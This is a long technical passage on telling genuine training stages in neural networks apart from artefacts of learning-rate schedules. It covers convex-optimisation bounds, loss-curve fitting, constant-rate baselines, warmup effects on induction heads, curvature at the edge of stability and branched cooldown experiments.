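A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a loss can't trap the weights in a poor solution and later release them into a better one, so it rules out one common picture of a stage. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, took an upper bound on the loss of SGD in this setting and compared its shape with real loss curves. After T updates with learning rates η₁ to η_T, the expected excess loss is at most

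$$\underbrace{\frac{D^2}{2R_1}}_{\text{distance}} + \underbrace{\frac{Q_1}{2R_1}}_{\text{average noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k\,Q_k}{2\,R_k\,R_{k+1}}}_{\text{last weights}}$$

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and R_k is the sum of the learning rates from update k to update T. Q_k is the sum of η_t²G_t² over the same updates, where G_t is an upper limit on the typical size of the gradient at update t. The distance term shrinks as the accumulated learning rate grows. If G_t is a constant G, the average-noise term is G²/2 times an average of the learning rates, in which higher rates count for more. The last-weights term accounts for using the final weights instead of an average over the run. This term is large when the latest updates are as big as the earlier ones, because the final weights then depend heavily on the last few noisy gradients.

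At a constant learning rate, the last-weights term in the bound grows with the logarithm of T, and a cooldown removes this logarithm. As an example, suppose D and G are 1, the learning rate is 0.025, and the run lasts 400 updates, with or without a linear cooldown over the last 80.

| Term | Update 320 | Update 400, constant rate | Update 400, after cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.0625 | 0.0500 | 0.0556 |
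| Average noise | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0120 |
| Last weights | 0.0793 | 0.0821 | 0.0416 |
| Total | 0.1543 | 0.1446 | 0.1092 |

The cooldown run reduces the distance term less than the constant run does, but its last-weights term almost halves, which causes the sudden drop.

Schaipp and colleagues found that the bound closely matched the shape of the validation loss curve for a 210-million-parameter language model, under both cosine and WSD schedules and for several run lengths. The bound also predicts that the best peak rate for a schedule that decays linearly from the start is about twice the best peak rate for one with a 20% cooldown. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, the best rates differed by almost exactly that factor.

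An upper bound can have a shape that the loss doesn't, so Schaipp and colleagues made two more checks. They computed a lower bound on the worst-case loss of gradient descent on convex functions for a run of 60 updates, and it also dropped during the cooldown. They then ran gradient descent on a convex problem with two unknowns, minimising the largest error across 20 linear equations. The loss fell suddenly in the cooldown, even though nothing was random. The function has sharp creases, and steps of a constant size keep jumping across them.

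The predicted drop depends on gradient norms not shrinking towards zero. If they fall as one over the square root of time, or faster, the bound no longer shows a clear drop. A researcher using this null prediction should therefore log the gradient norm during the stable phase. If the norm was already heading towards zero, the bound gives little reason to expect a sharp fall in the loss, and any such fall needs another explanation.

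The theory covers SGD on convex losses, but the language models were trained with AdamW on a non-convex loss, and Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why the match is so good. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) offer part of an answer in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*. In a 160-million-parameter language model and a small image classifier, they found that the downhill direction at nearly every checkpoint they sampled pointed at least partly towards the final weights. AdamW's steps also pointed broadly downhill. The loss along the training path therefore behaved almost as if it were convex.

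### The river valley

The convex bound reproduces the drop without describing the landscape. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* proposes that the landscape resembles a deep valley with a river along its floor. The weights make lasting progress by moving downstream, along a nearly flat direction, while noise bounces them between the steep sides and adds to the loss. A high learning rate increases both motions. A cooldown reduces the bouncing, so the loss falls and reflects how far downstream the weights have moved.

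*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) presents the simplest example, a loss of γx₁²/2 − x₂, where γ sets the steepness of the valley's sides and the river is the line x₁ = 0. A version with a more realistic slope along the river is ½x₁² − 0.01x₂, with noise of variance 1 in the steep direction only. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.01 per 1,000 updates. If the rate then drops to 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.023 within 200 updates, then by only 0.001 per 1,000. The plot shows a slow decline, a sudden drop and a near-plateau, which is enough to count as a training stage.

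The theorems behind the picture need strong assumptions:

- At every point on the river, the gradient points along the flattest direction.
- All other directions are much steeper, and the flattest direction turns only slowly.
- For SGD, the river is straight, the noise acts only across it, and the learning rate is small enough.

Under these assumptions, the noise part of the loss at a constant learning rate is about (d − 1)ησ²/2, where d is the number of weights. The rest is the loss at a point on the river, and the accumulated learning rate determines how far downstream that point lies. The exact calculation above for a quadratic valley gives half that noise term, so the proportionality to η is more useful than the coefficient.

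Wen and colleagues tested the valley picture by interpolation. They took two checkpoints from the same run of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. For checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens of constant-rate training, the loss dipped in the middle, as if the two lay on different sides of a valley. When they decayed the learning rate from 20 billion tokens onward and mixed the checkpoints from before and after the decay, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

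The noisy quadratic model explains why the loss dips midway between two checkpoints. If the checkpoints are far enough apart for their noise to be independent, averaging them halves the variance, so an excess loss of 0.026 at each checkpoint becomes 0.013 at the midpoint.

Belloni and colleagues saw both shapes in their language model and in their image classifier, so the test isn't specific to language. Running it on any reported stage that coincides with a cooldown takes a few evaluations. A hump in the loss between the checkpoints would count against the simple river-valley account. A smooth fall is consistent with that account but doesn't prove that the network formed no new structure, since a new mechanism could also develop gradually.

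#### What a cooldown changes besides noise

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. To test this, they invented a language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. In a simple model of this language, the curvature associated with a city at the best solution equals 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. The curvature is 0.18 for a city where 90% of residents share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. The steep sides of the valley therefore correspond to cities where names are hard to predict, and the river corresponds to cities where they are easy to predict.

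They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on sentences about these residents, once at a constant rate and once with a decaying rate. The decay helped more for cities with less predictable names (rank correlation 0.388). For the predictable cities, the model trained with decay was on average slightly worse than the constant-rate one.

The cooldown changed which predictions the model made well. If it had only removed noise evenly, all the cities should have improved. The choice of marker therefore matters, because scores on a test that relies on calibrated guesses among many options could jump during a cooldown while scores on a test of fixed facts barely move. The correlation is moderate and comes from an artificial language, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in ordinary pretraining.

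Belloni and colleagues also found that the curvature increased during the cooldown, and that the weights moved along steeper directions early in the cooldown than just before it. They interpret this to mean that smaller steps let the optimizer follow steep directions it had previously overshot. If so, some of the drop in loss may be real learning that the high learning rate had prevented and the cooldown enabled, rather than earlier learning that the cooldown revealed.

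The shape of the WSD curve can also be explained without a river valley. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) studied a model that learns only how to weight a fixed set of features, so it can't form new ones. They derived an exact step-by-step formula for its loss under any schedule. For hard tasks, the best schedule was a long constant phase followed by a short decay, because that balances slow learning against noise. The loss curve alone can't show which explanation is right, but this matters less for a null prediction, since they all predict that the loss will drop when the learning rate falls.

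### Fitting a loss curve and inspecting the residual

These models predict the shape of the drop, but their noise levels and curvatures are unknown for a real network. To predict its size, researchers can fit a formula to other runs of the same network. The multi-power law, from Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, takes the whole schedule as its input:

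$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,S(t)^{-a} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\,\eta_k^{-c}\,S_k(t)\right)^{-b}\right]$$

S(t) is the accumulated learning rate up to update t, including warmup, and S_k(t) is the part accumulated from update k onwards. Update numbering starts after warmup. The first two terms describe steady progress, which slows as S grows. The sum further reduces the predicted loss for every cut in the learning rate. Each reduction is proportional to the size of the cut, starts near zero and approaches its full value as training continues. The law has seven constants to fit: L₀, A, B, C, a, b and c.

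Luo and colleagues found this form by studying single-step cuts in the learning rate. After a cut, the extra reduction in loss kept growing slowly for a long time, and a power law fitted it better than the exponential that a single curvature would give. They also proved that SGD on a quadratic produces a similar law when its curvatures and noise levels follow certain power-law distributions. This is the steep drop and long tail described earlier.

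The law was fitted to three runs with constant, cosine and two-step schedules, then used to predict runs with other schedules, including WSD. For models with 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error was between 0.004 and 0.005. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.001, so no prediction of a single run could be reliably more accurate than that.

To use such a law as a control, a researcher fits it to at least two runs with the same model, data and batch size but different schedules. The fit must exclude the run with the suspected stage, because the law's seven adjustable constants could fit part of the stage. The researcher then predicts that run's loss curve from its schedule and subtracts the prediction from the observed loss to get the residual. The researcher should decide in advance how large a residual counts as meaningful, based on the law's prediction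 errors on another held-out run.

Suppose the fitted law predicts a loss of 2.948 at the end of the drop in the opening example, where the measured loss was 2.95. The residual of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error, so the schedule is enough to explain the loss. If the law predicts 2.99 instead, the loss is 0.04 lower than predicted, about eight times the typical error, and the cause needs further investigation.

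The timing of the residual helps identify its cause. If it appears at the start of the cooldown and grows in step with the fall in the learning rate, the fitted B may just be too small. If it appears partway through, while the rate is falling smoothly, it is harder to explain by a poor fit. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget language model, fits the law in steps. It starts with the progress terms, then adds an immediate drop in loss for each cut in the learning rate, and finally lets that drop happen gradually. Comparing the residuals after each step shows how much of a drop depends on each assumption.

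The law's known weaknesses can produce false residuals. Luo and colleagues saw larger deviations in very long runs and at high peak rates, and the law ignores the details of warmup. It also can't account for a change in the data mix, so a residual at the start of Agaram's decay phase could simply reflect the new data.

#### Why a small residual is weak evidence

The smooth decline in a law fitted to real runs reflects everything those networks learned at the usual pace, including any new structure, so the law doesn't describe a network that learns nothing. For example, in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, with learning-rate warmup but no decay, and tracked its loss on individual tokens in held-out text. Many of these losses stayed flat, fell sharply and then stayed flat again.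 The falls came at different times, so the average loss still followed a smooth power law.

A new mechanism that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.002 nats, which is less than the typical error of the multi-power law. A small residual therefore doesn't rule out a new mechanism, though a large one is evidence that something besides the schedule affected the loss.

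These methods also predict only the loss. Neither a noisy quadratic nor a fitted law contains information about attention heads, so neither can predict the prefix-matching score at update 81,000 if only the learning rate had changed. Direct study has so far given little guidance either. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) describes the mechanistic changes during a cooldown as still unclear, after experiments on the quality of internal features led to no useful conclusions. The null prediction for a structural marker such as the prefix-matching score therefore has to come from another training run with a different schedule.

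## Training at a constant learning rate as a baseline

The simplest comparison run is identical to the original except that it keeps the learning rate constant. If a marker changes during this run, a change in the learning rate cannot have triggered it.

*The Quantum Shortcut* (2026) reports a result that needs this control. It compares sequence models that compute with complex numbers against ordinary ones over 1,000 updates. The complex models reached every target loss between updates 75 and 247, but the learning rate was rising until update 750, so their lead could have come from the warmup. For one of the two model types, the lead lasted beyond the warmup. This rules out only an effect of the rising rate, because the rate followed a cosine decay for the remaining 250 updates. The paper names a constant-rate run as the control that would rule out other effects of the schedule.

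### Setting up the runs

Each constant-rate run should start from the same initial weights as the original run and use the same batches in the same order. Otherwise, a difference in onset could come from the random seed or the data. But when the batch order is fixed, an onset that falls on the same update at every rate could be due to a particular batch. One more run with the data reshuffled can check this.

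Three learning rates are a sensible minimum, including the original schedule's peak and its rate at the suspected onset of the stage. Each rate needs two runs, one at the full rate from the first update and one with a short warmup. The warmup run isn't strictly constant, but its rate stops changing long before most stages begin.

The runs also have to last long enough. Suppose a stage begins at update 50,000 of the 100,000-update cosine run described earlier, when the rate has fallen from 0.001 to about 0.0005 and the accumulated learning rate is about 41. A run at a constant rate of 0.001 reaches that total at update 41,000, one at 0.0005 at update 81,000, and one at 0.00025 at update 162,000. A run that stops earlier can't show that the stage is absent, because its weights have had less chance to move. Each run should also pass update 50,000, in case the number of updates matters more than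 the accumulated learning rate, and then continue for perhaps 50% longer to allow for variation between seeds.

### Why one constant rate isn't neutral

A constant learning rate is still a schedule, and its value affects much of training. The most familiar effect is noise, which keeps the loss higher than it would be after a cooldown.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this gap in larger models. They compared models trained at a constant rate after warmup with models trained on cosine, linear and WSD schedules. The constant-rate models finished with a higher validation loss than the best decaying schedule, by 0.071 at 1 billion parameters and 0.127 at 8 billion. They also finished in flatter regions of the loss. But after instruction fine-tuning, they scored higher than the best of the decayed models,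 by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 8 billion. The two kinds of run therefore differ by more than noise, and a researcher shouldn't treat the constant-rate model as the original with its cooldown removed.

The learning rate also changes the strength of weight decay, because each AdamW update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the rate times a fixed coefficient. At the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, an unused weight would halve in 14,000 updates, but at a tenth of the learning rate it would take 140,000. If a stage depends on old weights fading away, it will come later at the lower rate for that reason alone. Raising the coefficient to keep its product with the rate constant removes this difference.

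### Induction heads and a 100-update warmup

The clearest published case of a stage that depends on the constant rate and the warmup is in Qu and Liu's January 2026 blog post, *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*. They trained a two-layer transformer on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They chose natural text because the heads they obtained from synthetic data rarely worked on repeated random sequences. The model has a width of 768 (the length of the vector that represents each token), 12 attention heads per layer, and the usual feed-forward layers after attention.

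Their marker is the highest prefix-matching score of any head, measured on a random sequence of ten tokens repeated five times. The score expected by chance is about 0.1.

The first experiment used three constant learning rates with no warmup: 0.00006, 0.0006 and 0.006. To give the weights a similar chance to move, each run stopped when the learning rates summed over its updates reached 3, which took 50,000, 5,000 and 500 updates respectively. The score stayed low in all three runs.

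They then raised the rate from zero to the same three levels over the first 100 updates and held it there. Induction heads now formed at 0.0006, but not at the lower or higher rate. Because 500 updates might have been too few at 0.006, they extended that run to 5,000, but the heads still did not form.

A linear warmup of 100 updates lowers the accumulated rate of the 0.0006 run by only 0.03, or 1%. The run with warmup therefore formed induction heads with slightly less total movement than the run without it. Something about the first 100 updates mattered far more than their share of training. Of the warmup lengths Qu and Liu tried at this rate, 100 updates made the heads emerge fastest.

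Decaying the learning rate made little difference. With a 100-update warmup followed by a cosine decay over the rest of the 5,000 updates, induction heads formed at a peak learning rate of 0.0006 but not at 0.006. This is good evidence that the decay neither triggers nor prevents induction heads in this model.

If the failed decay run ended with a learning rate near zero, the rate was below 0.0006 for roughly the last 1,000 updates, and the heads still didn't form. Either 1,000 updates were too few, or the early period at a high rate had left the weights in a state from which heads form slowly.

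Qu and Liu describe the work as an early exploration, and they don't mention repeating the runs with other random seeds. The runs with and without warmup clearly differ, but the size of the difference could depend on the particular initialisation.

### Absence or delay

Induction heads can form without a learning-rate warmup. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate of 0.001 formed them, though it took many more updates.

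| | Qu and Liu | Hoogland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2, with feed-forward layers | 2, attention only |
| Width | 768 | 256 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 8 |
| Constant rates without warmup | 0.00006, 0.0006, 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Updates | 50,000, 5,000, 500 | 50,000 |
| Accumulated rate at the end | 3 | 50 |
| Induction heads | None | Formed at updates 8,500–17,000 |

Qu and Liu's runs may have ended too soon. Hoogland and colleagues' model was still in the stage of learning common short sequences at update 3,000, when its accumulated rate reached 3, and at update 5,000. Anyone who had stopped that run at either of Qu and Liu's limits would have concluded that a constant rate of 0.001 doesn't produce induction heads.

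There is also a rough estimate of when the heads should have formed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits a formula to runs with many batch sizes and context lengths. The onset, in updates, is

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the context length in tokens. Model size had no significant effect, and the formula has no term for the learning rate. For Hoogland and colleagues' settings, 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 1,400 updates, so their model was about six times slower than predicted.

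Qu and Liu don't report their batch size, but they adapted their code from nanoGPT, a small public training program. With its defaults, which amount to 480 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 800 updates. With only 12 texts per update, it gives about 3,100. Both fit within the run's 5,000 updates. But if the onset were delayed sixfold, as in the other model, it would come at about update 4,800 or 19,000, near the end of the run or beyond it.

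Something other than the missing warmup may have delayed Hoogland and colleagues' model, which also has a much smaller vocabulary, is narrower and lacks feed-forward layers. They also supply each token's position directly to the attention calculation, which should make it easier to form the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on.

Width also makes the learning rates hard to compare. Under a common scaling rule, the best Adam rate for a network's internal weights is inversely proportional to its width, so a rate of 0.001 at width 256 corresponds to about 0.00033 at width 768. That falls between Qu and Liu's two lowest rates, which are ten times apart. A run at about that rate might have formed induction heads without warmup.

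We can therefore conclude that warmup made induction heads form sooner in Qu and Liu's model at a learning rate of 0.0006, but not that they could never have formed without it. The evidence that they don't form at all is stronger at 0.006, where the run with warmup had formed none by an accumulated learning rate of 30, ten times the original budget.

Extending the fixed 0.0006 run from 5,000 to 50,000 updates would settle most of this. If the heads appear at update 12,000, for example, warmup changed when the stage happens. If they never appear, a second test could start from the checkpoint at update 5,000, cut the rate to zero and raise it again over 100 updates. If heads form soon afterwards, that would suggest that warmup enables the stage no matter when the warmup happens. If they still don't form, the damage probably happened at the start of training.

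### How so short a warmup could matter

The most likely explanation involves curvature, which tends to be high at the start of training. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, propose that curvature is at most a constant plus a multiple of how far the loss is above its minimum. They show that common architectures satisfy this condition and prove that a rate adapted to it converges faster than a fixed one.

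As an invented example, suppose the curvature can be at most 10 + 50Δ, where Δ is the excess loss. At the start, when Δ is 8, the curvature could be as high as 410, so plain gradient descent is only certain to be stable at learning rates below 2/410, or about 0.005. Once Δ has fallen to 1, that limit rises to 2/60, or about 0.033. A warmup keeps the learning rate low while the excess loss is high.

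The amount of warmup a model needs varies. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports unstable training with warmups lasting 1–5% of the run and smoother curves at 10%. Qu and Liu's best warmup lasted only 2% of their 5,000 updates, and longer warmups delayed the induction heads. A warmup that smooths the loss curve may therefore not bring the earliest onset, so it is worth trying several lengths.

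*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) analyses warmup along one direction of a quadratic loss, with curvature h, when the peak learning rate η exceeds the stability limit of 2/h. The loss in that direction shrinks while the rate is still low and grows at every update once the rate reaches its peak. With a peak rate 5% above the limit, a 100-update warmup offsets the later growth for only about 1,100 updates in total. In this model, a short warmup can only delay the instability. If a 100-update warmup keeps a real network stable for the whole run, the curvature must have fallen or stayed low enough for the peak rate to be stable.

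This fits Qu and Liu's results at 0.0006 and 0.006, but they didn't measure curvature, so it remains a hypothesis. Warmup also gives Adam time to collect gradients for its moment estimates before it takes large steps. A researcher could separate these explanations by computing gradients for 100 updates without moving the weights, then training at the full rate. If induction heads formed, the moment estimates would be the likelier explanation. If they didn't, the weights probably had to move gradually at first.

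### Structure hidden by a constant rate

A marker can also stay flat at a constant rate because the rate hides what the network has learned. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The paper's network classifies measurements from a quantum simulator, an array of trapped atoms that imitates a magnetic material. It has five parallel branches, each examining a differently shaped patch of atoms and outputting one number. A penalty pushes every output towards zero, so only branches that help with the classification should remain active, and the structural question is which ones do.

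In practice, the outputs of inactive branches don't reach zero. When a branch barely helps, nearly all of its gradient comes from the penalty and has a constant size. Adam's steps don't depend on the scale of the gradients, so each step is about as large as the learning rate, however strong the penalty is. At a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring momentum, an output of 0.004 moves to −0.006, then back to 0.004, and keeps alternating. This example treats the output as if Adam updated it directly. Adam actually updates the weights that produce the output, but Cybiński and colleagues show that the size of the remaining output is still proportional to the learning rate.

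With the learning rate fixed at 0.01, the inactive branches stayed at about 0.01 in size and overlapped with the weakest active ones. When the rate fell during training, the inactive branches shrank with it and the active ones stood out. All four schedules tested separated the two groups by the end of training: cosine decay, exponential decay, a one-cycle schedule and a rule that halves the rate when validation stops improving. The reduction in the rate therefore mattered more than the exact shape of the schedule.

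Someone who looked only at the constant-rate run could wrongly conclude that the network had not selected a few useful branches. With only the run with repeated halvings, they could mistake the fall in inactive outputs after each halving for a new training stage, even though the network was not using those branches.

Lowering the rate may still have changed which branches the network selected, since the comparison is between separate training runs. One check that takes little compute is to average each branch's signed output over several hundred updates at the constant rate. An inactive branch's fluctuations around zero would mostly cancel, while an active branch's average would be clearly different from zero.

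The same problem can affect any marker that measures something small. Running the baseline at several learning rates helps detect it. If a marker stays flat at 0.01 when the learning rate is 0.01, and at 0.001 when the rate is 0.001, its level reflects the size of the updates, so its flatness isn't evidence that the structure is missing.

### Curvature follows the learning rate

Curvature is a particularly poor marker for comparing schedules, because it depends partly on the learning rate. When plain gradient descent uses the whole dataset for each update, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. This value is the limit of stability, and researchers call the behavior the edge of stability. The limit is 2,000 at a rate of 0.001 and 4,000 at 0.0005. A plot of curvature can therefore show a rise and a plateau even at a constant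 rate, and the height of the plateau depends on that rate.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined whether something similar happens in language models trained with AdamW on small batches. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and added a penalty to cancel any negative curvature, because negative curvature would make the approximation unstable at every learning rate. They then simulated training at a range of learning rates around the real one. They defined q as the lowest rate at which the simulation diverged, divided by the real rate, and counted a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if q was between 0.9 and 1.1.

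In one set of experiments, they abruptly cut the learning rate partway through training a 43-million-parameter model. Before the cut, nearly all the checkpoints were at the edge.

| Rate before the cut | Rate after the cut | Checkpoints at the edge after the cut | Median q after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0012 | None | 1.3 |
| 0.002 | 0.0009 | None | 1.4 |
| 0.002 | 0.0006 | None | Above the tested range |
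| 0.008 | 0.0056 | 26 of 36 | Not given |
| 0.004 | 0.0028 | 7 of 36 | Not given |
| 0.0005 | 0.00035 | None | Not given |

If the loss landscape around the weights had stayed the same, cutting the rate from 0.002 to 0.0012 would have raised q from about 1 to about 1.7. The median q was only 1.3, so the highest stable rate had fallen by roughly a fifth. After the cut to 0.0009, it fell by more than a third. The simplest explanation is that smaller steps allowed the curvature to increase, although the highest stable rate also depends on how much the curvature varies between batches.

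The curvature often did not fully adjust to the new rate. It reached the limit set by that rate at many checkpoints when the rate remained high, but never did within the run after the largest cut. Batch size also mattered. In runs with 256 texts per batch, the simulations remained stable at every tested rate from update 3,600 onwards, so the rate was no longer holding the curvature at its limit.

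These results limit the use of curvature as a marker. Curvature is expected to rise after the learning rate falls even if the network forms no new mechanism, and it can differ throughout between two baselines at different constant rates. The prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it measures where a head attends. Curvature can still help in choosing the baselines. At a peak rate of 0.04, far above the best one, the highest stable rate averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was higher. If a stage is missing from such a run, instability may be the reason.

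### A flat and a decayed continuation of SmolLM3

The most direct way to test whether learning-rate decay increases curvature is to continue training from one checkpoint twice, once with decay and once without. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion did this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) with SmolLM3, a public language model with 3 billion parameters. They couldn't compute the curvature of such a large model directly, so they added a little random noise to its weights and measured how much its predictions changed. On a model with 14 million parameters, this estimate closely followed the true curvature.

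They first measured the saved checkpoints of SmolLM3 and Apertus, a model with 8 billion parameters. Both models were trained with a WSD schedule. The estimate was flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply during the cooldown, as Cai and colleagues' results would suggest. But the developers may have changed other things at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the decay caused the rise.

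For the controlled test, Rofin and colleagues started two runs from the SmolLM3 checkpoint at update 3,800,000 and trained each for 2,000 more updates of 2 million tokens each. One run kept the original learning rate of 0.0002 throughout, and the other lowered it linearly to zero after the first 1,000 updates. The estimate followed a similar curve in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly, although they had expected it to rise only in the run that lowered the rate.

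Rofin and colleagues suspect that replacing SmolLM3's data mix with a different dataset may have disturbed the curvature, and that 2,000 updates may be too few to see the trend. They didn't extend the test because it had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs. They say they can't technically claim a causal link between decay and sharpness.

The flat run makes the first explanation easier to assess. Both runs used the new data, so switching to it can't by itself explain a difference between them, but the switch could have caused changes large enough to hide one. Without the flat run, one might also have wrongly attributed the slight fall to the decay.

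The second explanation seems more likely. Over the last 1,000 updates, the decayed run had an accumulated rate of 0.1, half that of the flat run. As the rate approaches zero, the weights move less and become less likely to reach a region of higher curvature. A better test would lower the rate partway, for example to 0.0001, and continue both runs on the original data for much longer.

### What different outcomes support

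The table applies when the runs share their data and initial weights, and each is long enough to reach the suspected onset on both measures of training time.

| Result of the constant-rate runs | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The marker changes at about the same update at every rate | The stage doesn't need a changing rate, and its timing depends little on the level | Reshuffle the data, in case one batch is responsible |
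| The marker changes at every rate, but later at lower ones | The network learns the structure without a schedule, and the rate shifts the onset | Compare the accumulated rate at each onset |
| The marker changes only within a middle range of rates | The level of the rate enables the stage, or the low-rate runs ended too early | Extend the low-rate runs, and test the high-rate ones for instability |
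| The marker changes only in runs with a warmup | Warmup enables the stage or brings it forward | Extend the runs without warmup, and add a warmup partway through |
| The marker never changes, but it did during the original cooldown | The cooldown triggered, enabled or revealed the stage | Start cooldowns from several constant-rate checkpoints |
| The marker is flat at a level proportional to the rate | The update size may be hiding the structure | Lower the rate briefly, or average the marker's signed values |
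| The curvature changes, but no structural marker does | The optimizer is responding to the rate, with no sign of a new mechanism | Repeat with a structural marker suited to the suspected mechanism |

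## Branching cooldowns from many checkpoints of one run

A marker can stay flat during a constant-rate run even though it moved during the original run's cooldown. Branching cooldowns from several checkpoints of the constant-rate run can help explain why. If a branch trains on the same data as the constant-rate run, the two differ at any token count only in their learning rates since the branch point. The branches differ from one another in how long the network trained before its cooldown.

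### Setting up the branches

The main run saves a full snapshot at regular intervals, including the weights, the optimizer's state and the random number generator's state. Without the optimizer's moment estimates, a branch would differ from the main run in more than its learning-rate schedule. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), a paper on gravitational-wave analysis, describes saving the generator's key so that a resumed run draws the same batches as an uninterrupted one. With Adam, a snapshot holds three numbers per weight, the weight itself and two moment estimates. At four bytes per number, a model with 160 million parameters needs about 1.9 gigabytes per snapshot.

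At least one branch should start well before the suspected stage, one or two during it, and one after it. Without an early branch, a skill the network learned much earlier can look like an effect of the schedule.

In the gravitational-wave paper, the cooldown takes up a fraction c of the branch's total length, so a branch from epoch k ends at epoch k/(1 − c). With c at 0.2, a branch from epoch 40 ends at epoch 50 and matches a run planned for 50 epochs from the start. To compare the size of the jump across branches, it's better to give every cooldown the same number of tokens. Otherwise later branches have longer cooldowns, which alone may make their jumps larger.

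The researcher uses held-out text to measure each marker at the branch point, several times during the cooldown and at its end, and takes the same measurements on the main run at the same token counts. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, by Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, reports that a constant-rate checkpoint predicted its most recent training batches unusually well, and that this bias took a different form after a cooldown. A score on training text would therefore mix the change in this bias with any change in skill.

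The data mix and context length must also stay the same, so the decay phase of Kumaresan and colleagues' Tamil model cannot serve as a control.

Branching takes much less compute than training separate models. Suppose a run of 100 billion tokens has branches at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion, and each cooldown lasts for 20% of the tokens before it. The cooldowns take 2.4, 5.6, 9.2, 12.8 and 16.4 billion tokens, or about 46 billion in total. Training five separate models to the same endpoints would take about 278 billion, because each run would repeat the constant-rate part.

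*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) estimates how much computation this method would have saved in a much larger project, the Chinchilla study of how model size and data affect loss. One long run per model size with 10% cooldowns would have needed about 2.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations instead of 5.6 × 10²³.

Branching from one run saves compute, but the branches share one early history. If an unusual initialisation caused the stage, every branch inherits its effects, so agreement among five branches does not count as five independent confirmations. Repeating two of the branches on a second main run with a different seed would test this. Varying the data order within one branch gives a rough measure of noise, as Dremov and colleagues did for their comparisons.

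### Reading the branches

The table shows three invented patterns for a marker that runs from 0 to 1. It uses the same branches as the cost example, and each entry gives the score before and after the cooldown.

| Branch starts at | Equal jumps | Same token count | Earlier in the branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| 28 billion | 0.22 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.55 |
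| 46 billion | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.02 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| 64 billion | 0.24 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.66 |
| 82 billion | 0.25 → 0.35 | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
| Main run | No step | Step at 50 billion | Step at 70 billion |

The score rises by 0.10 in every branch, however long the network trained beforehand, and never jumps in the main run, which suggests that the jump comes from the learning-rate schedule. If the marker measures a skill, the network may still have learned it before 12 billion tokens, and the high learning rate may have hidden it since. A cooldown branched from 3 billion tokens would test this.

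If a step comes at the same token count in the main run and the branches, that suggests it comes from what the network learned. In the second pattern, the main run's step comes at 50 billion tokens. The branches from 12 and 28 billion end before then and show no step, while those from 64 and 82 billion start with a high score. Only the branch from 46 billion is cooling down at 50 billion, and its step comes at about the same point.

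The match may not be exact, because the weights change more slowly as the learning rate falls. If the step depends on the accumulated learning rate, a linear cooldown starting at 46 billion tokens would delay it from 50 billion to about 51.9 billion. A cooldown that lowers the rate faster could prevent it. The 1−sqrt cooldown described below lasts 9.2 billion tokens but accumulates only as much learning rate as 3.1 billion tokens at the full rate, and the step requires 4 billion. A missing step in one branch is therefore weak evidence that the structure depends on a high rate.

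In the third pattern, the step comes earlier in the branches than in the main run, which suggests that the constant learning rate kept it from appearing sooner. The network had apparently learned the skill by 28 billion tokens, although the main run didn't show it until 70 billion. The cooldown itself could also have formed the structure behind the skill, and distinguishing between these explanations requires cooldowns of different lengths.

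#### Jumps that are only roughly equal

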